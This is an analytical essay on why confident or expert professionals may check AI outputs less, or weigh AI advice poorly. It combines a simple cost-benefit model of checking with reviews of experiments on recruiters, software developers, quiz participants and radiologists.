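Confident people may also overstate their checking without meaning to. An accountant sure she would spot a mistake may count a ten-second glance as evaluating the output, while a less confident colleague who spends five minutes on it may feel he hasn't checked properly. This could produce some of the link between self-confidence and reported critical thinking even if confident people check no more than others. Lee and colleagues also found that participants who were happy with the AI's answer sometimes confused using less effort with needing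 less effort to think critically. People can also misremember, as did the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that had never appeared.

Other people may know that they didn't check and be unwilling to say so. Gillespie and colleagues warn that employees may have under-reported careless use even in their anonymous survey. This unwillingness may differ between professions. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people with expertise in medicine, law, journalism or the public sector, and a legal expert told them that even using ChatGPT for legal work had become slightly shameful. A lawyer who feels this way may be less willing to admit to skipping checks than a programmer whose employer encourages AI use.

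## Why confident or qualified users might check less

Not checking an AI's work can be sensible. If an accountant reread every reminder email that an AI drafted, the time she used would be worth more than the harm avoided by catching an occasional clumsy sentence. It therefore helps to work out when a check is worth making before asking what is wrong with people who check less.

### When checking pays

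A simple model compares the benefit of a check with its cost. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

- p is the chance, in the user's opinion, that the AI's output contains an error;
- d is the chance that a check would find the error;
- L is the loss if the error gets through;
- c is the cost of the check, which is mostly time.

Suppose the accountant reviews tax returns that an AI has prepared. A missed error costs €300, a check takes €10 worth of her time, and she finds 80% of errors when she checks. Checking is worthwhile if more than 10 / (0.8 × 300), or 4.2%, of the returns contain an error. She believes only 3% do, which would make a check worth €7.20, so she skips it. If the AI actually gets 8% of returns wrong, a check is worth €19.20, and she loses €9.20 on average each time she skips one.

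Her colleague knows tax law better. He finds 95% of errors, and checking a return takes only €5 worth of his time, so checking pays for him if more than 5 / (0.95 × 300), or 1.8%, of returns contain an error. Like her, he believes that 3% do, but he checks them.

Confidence in the tool therefore reduces checking, because it lowers p, while skill in the subject increases checking, because it raises d and lowers c. This fits the survey by Lee and colleagues, in which people reported less critical thinking when they were confident in the AI and more when they were confident that they could evaluate its output. A well-qualified professional who is also enthusiastic about AI is pulled both ways:

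| Believed error rate | Accountant (threshold 4.2%) | More skilled colleague (threshold 1.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Checks | Checks |
| 3% | Skips | Checks |
| 1% | Skips | Skips |

Overconfidence in the tool also costs skilled users more. If the true error rate is 8%, the colleague loses €17.80 each time he skips a check, almost twice as much as the accountant, because his checks are better and cheaper.

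General confidence with technology could affect different parts of the model. It could lower p if people who like technology expect it to work, or raise the user's own estimate of d if they think they know how software goes wrong.

The model explains why people don't look for errors, which is the weak form of automation bias. It fits the Greek experiment poorly because checking the grade against the checklist beside it took almost no effort, and the student was hypothetical, so leaving the error harmed no one. The model also doesn't explain why a teacher would see the mismatch and still leave the grade low. One possible explanation, suggested by the researchers, is that harshness looked like competence.

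### An AI that is usually right

A more accurate AI can lead to more missed errors. Suppose the accountant knows the true error rate. When the AI gets 8% of returns wrong, she checks them all and misses about 1.6 errors per 100 returns. A better AI gets only 4% wrong, which is just below her threshold for checking, so she stops checking and all four errors per 100 returns get through. Her average cost per return, including missed errors, falls from €14.80 to €12, but a client who suffers from the errors and doesn't pay for her time is worse off.

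In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua proves a similar result in a model where a person who makes an effort always gets the right answer. As the AI improves from useless to perfect, the combined accuracy of the person and the AI first falls and then rises.

He then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired through an online platform for freelancers. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software job and had to pick the applicants whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so Dell’Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly gave the recruiters no AI or one of three AI tools of different quality, and told them how accurate their tool was. They practised on eight applications with the AI and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results below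 cover the last 32 applications, with the adjusted effect of each tool added to the average for recruiters without AI:

| | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| AI right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| AI right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| AI right more than 99% of the time | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

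Recruiters followed the better tools more often, as the model predicted. But the claim that the 85% AI led to worse decisions than the 75% AI has only weak support. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, those using the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

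The time recruiters spent also suggests a different conclusion from the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent half as long again. So the experiment gives better evidence that people work harder when they know their AI is mediocre than that a good AI makes them lazy. In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with the high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, though the difference was not significant. The writer Ethan Mollick said they made worse ones, in a popular account that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*.

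The recruiters with the 85% AI were also far from asleep, because they overruled about 26 of every 100 recommendations. Overruling a wrong recommendation adds a correct decision and overruling a right one removes one. Since they ended up right 74% of the time, about 18 of the 26 recommendations they overruled must have been right. They would have done better to copy the AI every time. (The same calculation implies that recruiters with the 75% AI caught nearly all of its mistakes, which seems too good to be true, so these figures are only rough.)

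Dell'Acqua also compared recruiters by experience. The near-perfect AI raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by 16.8 points and of more experienced ones by 10.9, while the 75% AI raised it by 0.4 and 3.1 points respectively. He concludes that experienced recruiters think more independently, which helps when the AI is mediocre and hurts when it is excellent. That may be right, but the differences between the groups are only about 1.6 and 0.9 standard errors. Recruiters counted as experienced if they agreed that they had considerable experience, and 72% did. If the pattern is real, it counts against the idea that experienced professionals check less.

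People who are confident with technology could still be checking less because AI has worked better for them than for others. An experiment could test this by showing everyone the same record of right and wrong AI advice before the main task. If confident people still accepted more errors, the AI's past performance would not be the reason.

### Fluent answers

A chatbot usually answers in complete, assured sentences whether or not it is right, and people may mistake this for knowledge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides recent evidence on confidence in wrong answers. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details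 that online texts rarely mention, so the AI system was almost always wrong.

In the second study, the results without any payment for accuracy were:

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence | 30 | 76 |

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. It also reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, but the figures for those answers come from a different study in the series than the confidence ratings.

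Other participants in the same study gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so answering paid only if the chance of being right was above 50%. Participants with the AI rated their confidence at 74 on average, which means answering made sense given their beliefs. Those beliefs about the AI were wrong; in the checking model, p was too low.

Paying people made them somewhat more careful, as a higher L should. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without payment, and got 17% right instead of 10%. But they still declined to answer only 2% of the time. In a later study, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the share of people who declined to answer fell almost to zero again.

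These experiments compared having an AI with not having one, so they can't show that fluency caused the confidence. People may have trusted the AI because they assumed it knew a lot about films, or because any answer seemed better than none. Koch describes better evidence on fluency from Steyvers and colleagues. In their experiments with 301 people, longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch also cites research by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after the AI was gone.

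Fluency can't explain the Greek result, because the teachers saw only a grade from the AI. In jobs where people do read an AI's prose, fluency might explain why they miss errors, but it would explain who defers most only if it convinced some groups more than others. Researchers could test this by showing professionals of different ages and qualifications the same wrong answer in a plain and a polished version.

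### Misjudging how much a tool helps

Experienced professionals can be wrong about whether a tool helps them, even in work they know well. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet the developers thought AI had sped them up, according to the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026).

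A developer who wrongly thinks AI saves her an hour may also think its code is sound, which would lower p. But she might equally have lost time because she checked the code thoroughly. The slowdown is a measure of time, so it doesn't show whether the developers who overrated the tool most also let the most errors through. All the developers were experienced, so the trial also can't show whether experience makes developers more or less likely to overrate it.

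The result may also be out of date. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. AI now appeared to shorten tasks by 18% for developers from the first trial (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for newly recruited developers (15% shorter to 9% longer).

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the estimates probably leave out the tasks and people that AI helps most. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR says AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. So a developer who says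 today that AI makes her faster may be right.

The people who refused to work without AI matter most for this explanation, since they are presumably among the most confident in it. Any trial that requires people to do half their tasks without AI will have trouble recruiting them.

Live Science's *The more that people use AI* reports that in experiments with logic problems by Fernandes, Welsch and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy overestimated their performance with AI even more than others did. That resembles the result for self-rated AI literacy in the experiment with AI-generated videos. But people who overrate their scores don't necessarily miss more errors, as the example of Anna and Ben showed. To test whether the two are linked, researchers would have to ask professionals how much a tool helps them, measure how much it actually does, and plant errors in its output. If those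 who overrated the tool most caught as many errors as everyone else, this explanation would fail.

### Respect for consistent rules

Another conjecture is that people who have spent many years in education may have learned to respect rules that apply equally to everybody. They may think of an AI as an assessor that follows such rules, and of a colleague as someone with moods and favourites. If so, a teacher with a doctorate would be more reluctant to overrule an AI than a teacher with a bachelor's degree.

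The idea is plausible, but none of the experiments described so far tested it. Dell’Acqua, for example, recorded the recruiters' education only to adjust for it. Two features of the Greek experiment also count against the idea. An AI that applies fixed rules should deserve as much respect when its grade is too generous as when it is too harsh, yet the teachers with postgraduate degrees showed no significant label effect for lenient errors. The checklist also showed that a 5 did not follow from the rules, so a teacher who cared about consistency had a reason to correct it. Neither point is decisive, partly because the estimates for lenient errors were imprecise.

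A direct test would vary the grader's consistency separately from whether it is an AI. Researchers could tell some teachers that the grader, either an AI or a colleague, applies one fixed marking scheme to every pupil, and tell others that it judges each piece of work as a whole. If the conjecture is right, highly educated teachers should defer more than other teachers to a grader with a fixed scheme, even when that grader is a colleague. If teachers responded to the descriptions in the same way whatever their education, the conjecture would be wrong.

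### Experts who reject good advice

All four explanations are about accepting too much advice, but experts often accept too little. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that professional forecasters gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made the professionals less accurate.

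The checking model needs only a small addition to allow for this. A person who doesn't want to spend time comparing the AI's answer with her own can either accept the AI's answer or ignore it. If she thinks she is wrong in 2% of cases and the AI in 3%, she will ignore the AI. If she is actually wrong in 12% of cases and the AI in 8%, and each error costs €300, ignoring the AI costs her an average of €12 more per case than accepting its answers.

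In an experiment on personal finance by Wolczynski and colleagues, people made a series of decisions with advice from an AI and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. The advice was always sound, but people who rated their own financial expertise highly accepted less of it over time. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against one's own opinion. The decline was smaller when the AI sometimes gave no advice, even though the researchers chose those occasions at random. The decline is the opposite of what would happen if a good record made people complacent. However, these participants only considered themselves experts, and professionals who answer for their decisions might behave differently.

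#### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Professionals can give an AI's estimate too little weight and still move too far towards it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history or both. Definitive tests don't exist for most of these conditions, so the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

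The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, so they were not ignoring it, and only 16% thought it was inaccurate. Seeing the AI's estimates improved accuracy when the AI's confidence was very high and reduced it when its confidence was low.

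Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two estimates as independent although both were based partly on the same X-ray.

An example in odds shows how these errors combine. Suppose a radiologist thinks that pneumonia is three times as likely as not, which is a probability of 75%. The AI's estimate, taken alone, would multiply the odds by four. But the AI has mostly noticed the same shadow on the X-ray that she has, so its estimate should multiply her odds by only 1.5:

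| How she combines the evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 | 82% |
| As if the AI were independent | 3 × 4 = 12 | 92% |
| As if independent, but with half the proper weight | 3 × √4 = 6 | 86% |

In the last row she makes both errors. She gives the AI only half the weight an independent opinion would deserve, yet she becomes more certain than the evidence allows. Advising her to trust the AI more would make her judgment worse in this case, but so would advising her to trust it less in cases where the AI has noticed something she missed. The Danish doctors who used both an AI result and a dipstick also counted shared evidence twice.

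The researchers show that giving an AI's estimate too little weight can only reduce its benefit, but treating it as independent of the radiologist's own assessment can make it harmful. Because radiologists make these errors, the researchers estimate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate.

Other data on how people combine their opinions with an AI's fit a different account better. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to estimate, from photographs of faces, the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. They barely changed them when the AI confirmed a firm opinion, and changed them most when it contradicted one. Two other models predicted these changes better than the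 type Agarwal and colleagues used.

This makes the exact explanation for the radiologists' errors less certain, but it doesn't overturn the findings about radiologists, who had professional training and saw a probability instead of a short verdict. It also complicates the idea that confident people ignore AI, since the people with the firmest opinions changed them most when the AI disagreed. That is partly because someone who starts at 95% has more room to move down than someone who starts at 55%. Kovach and colleagues saw the same general pattern when they split participants by age, ability and confidence in their first estimate.

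### Explanations that need no psychology

Some differences between groups may arise from chance, from how people rate themselves, or from the different work they give to AI, rather than from a psychological cause.

#### Chance among many subgroups

The Greek experiment made at least 18 subgroup comparisons. If these were independent and there were no true differences, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The comparisons overlap, so the real chance is probably somewhat lower, but chance alone could still easily produce a surprising subgroup result.

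Picking out the largest differences also exaggerates them. Suppose the AI label affects younger teachers' grading by 0.1 grade points more than older teachers', and the estimate of that difference has a standard error of 0.2. The estimate can reach significance only if chance pushes it up to about 0.4 or more, at least four times the true difference. Anyone looking for a psychological explanation would then be trying to explain an effect much larger than the real one.

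Researchers could test whether a difference is due to chance by choosing one comparison in advance and repeating the experiment with new teachers. A chance difference would probably shrink or disappear.

#### Self-ratings near the top of the scale

The Greek teachers mostly rated their own technological literacy near the top of the scale, so the one-point difference that separated the two groups may have reflected modesty or mood.

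Random mistakes in rating people's confidence with technology usually make the difference between groups look smaller. Suppose the AI label has an effect of 0.5 points on people who are truly confident and 0.1 on everyone else. If a fifth of each group belongs in the other, the measured effects will be 0.42 and 0.18, and the gap will shrink from 0.40 to 0.24. This makes it harder to trust a study that uses crude ratings and finds no link with confidence.

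Mistakes could produce a false link only if they were not random. For example, people who give themselves the top rating may also answer quickly and so leave more wrong grades in place. But haste alone would affect both labels equally, so it could produce a label effect only if it mattered more when the grader was an AI.

#### Different work for the AI

People with the same habits can check different shares of an AI's output, like the younger and older lawyers who took equal care with each kind of document. In the checking model, suppose two programmers both check the AI's work only when its error rate is above 4.2%, and it gets 3% of the first one's simple tasks wrong and 6% of the second one's harder tasks. If both know these rates, the first never checks and the second always does. Their manager might conclude that the first programmer trusts AI too much, although that programmer has only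 given it work that it does well.

This could explain much of what appears in surveys and usage logs, where people choose their own tasks, but not the differences in the experiments with recruiters and radiologists, where the researchers chose the cases. In the Greek experiment, it could matter only for the comparison between humanities and science teachers.
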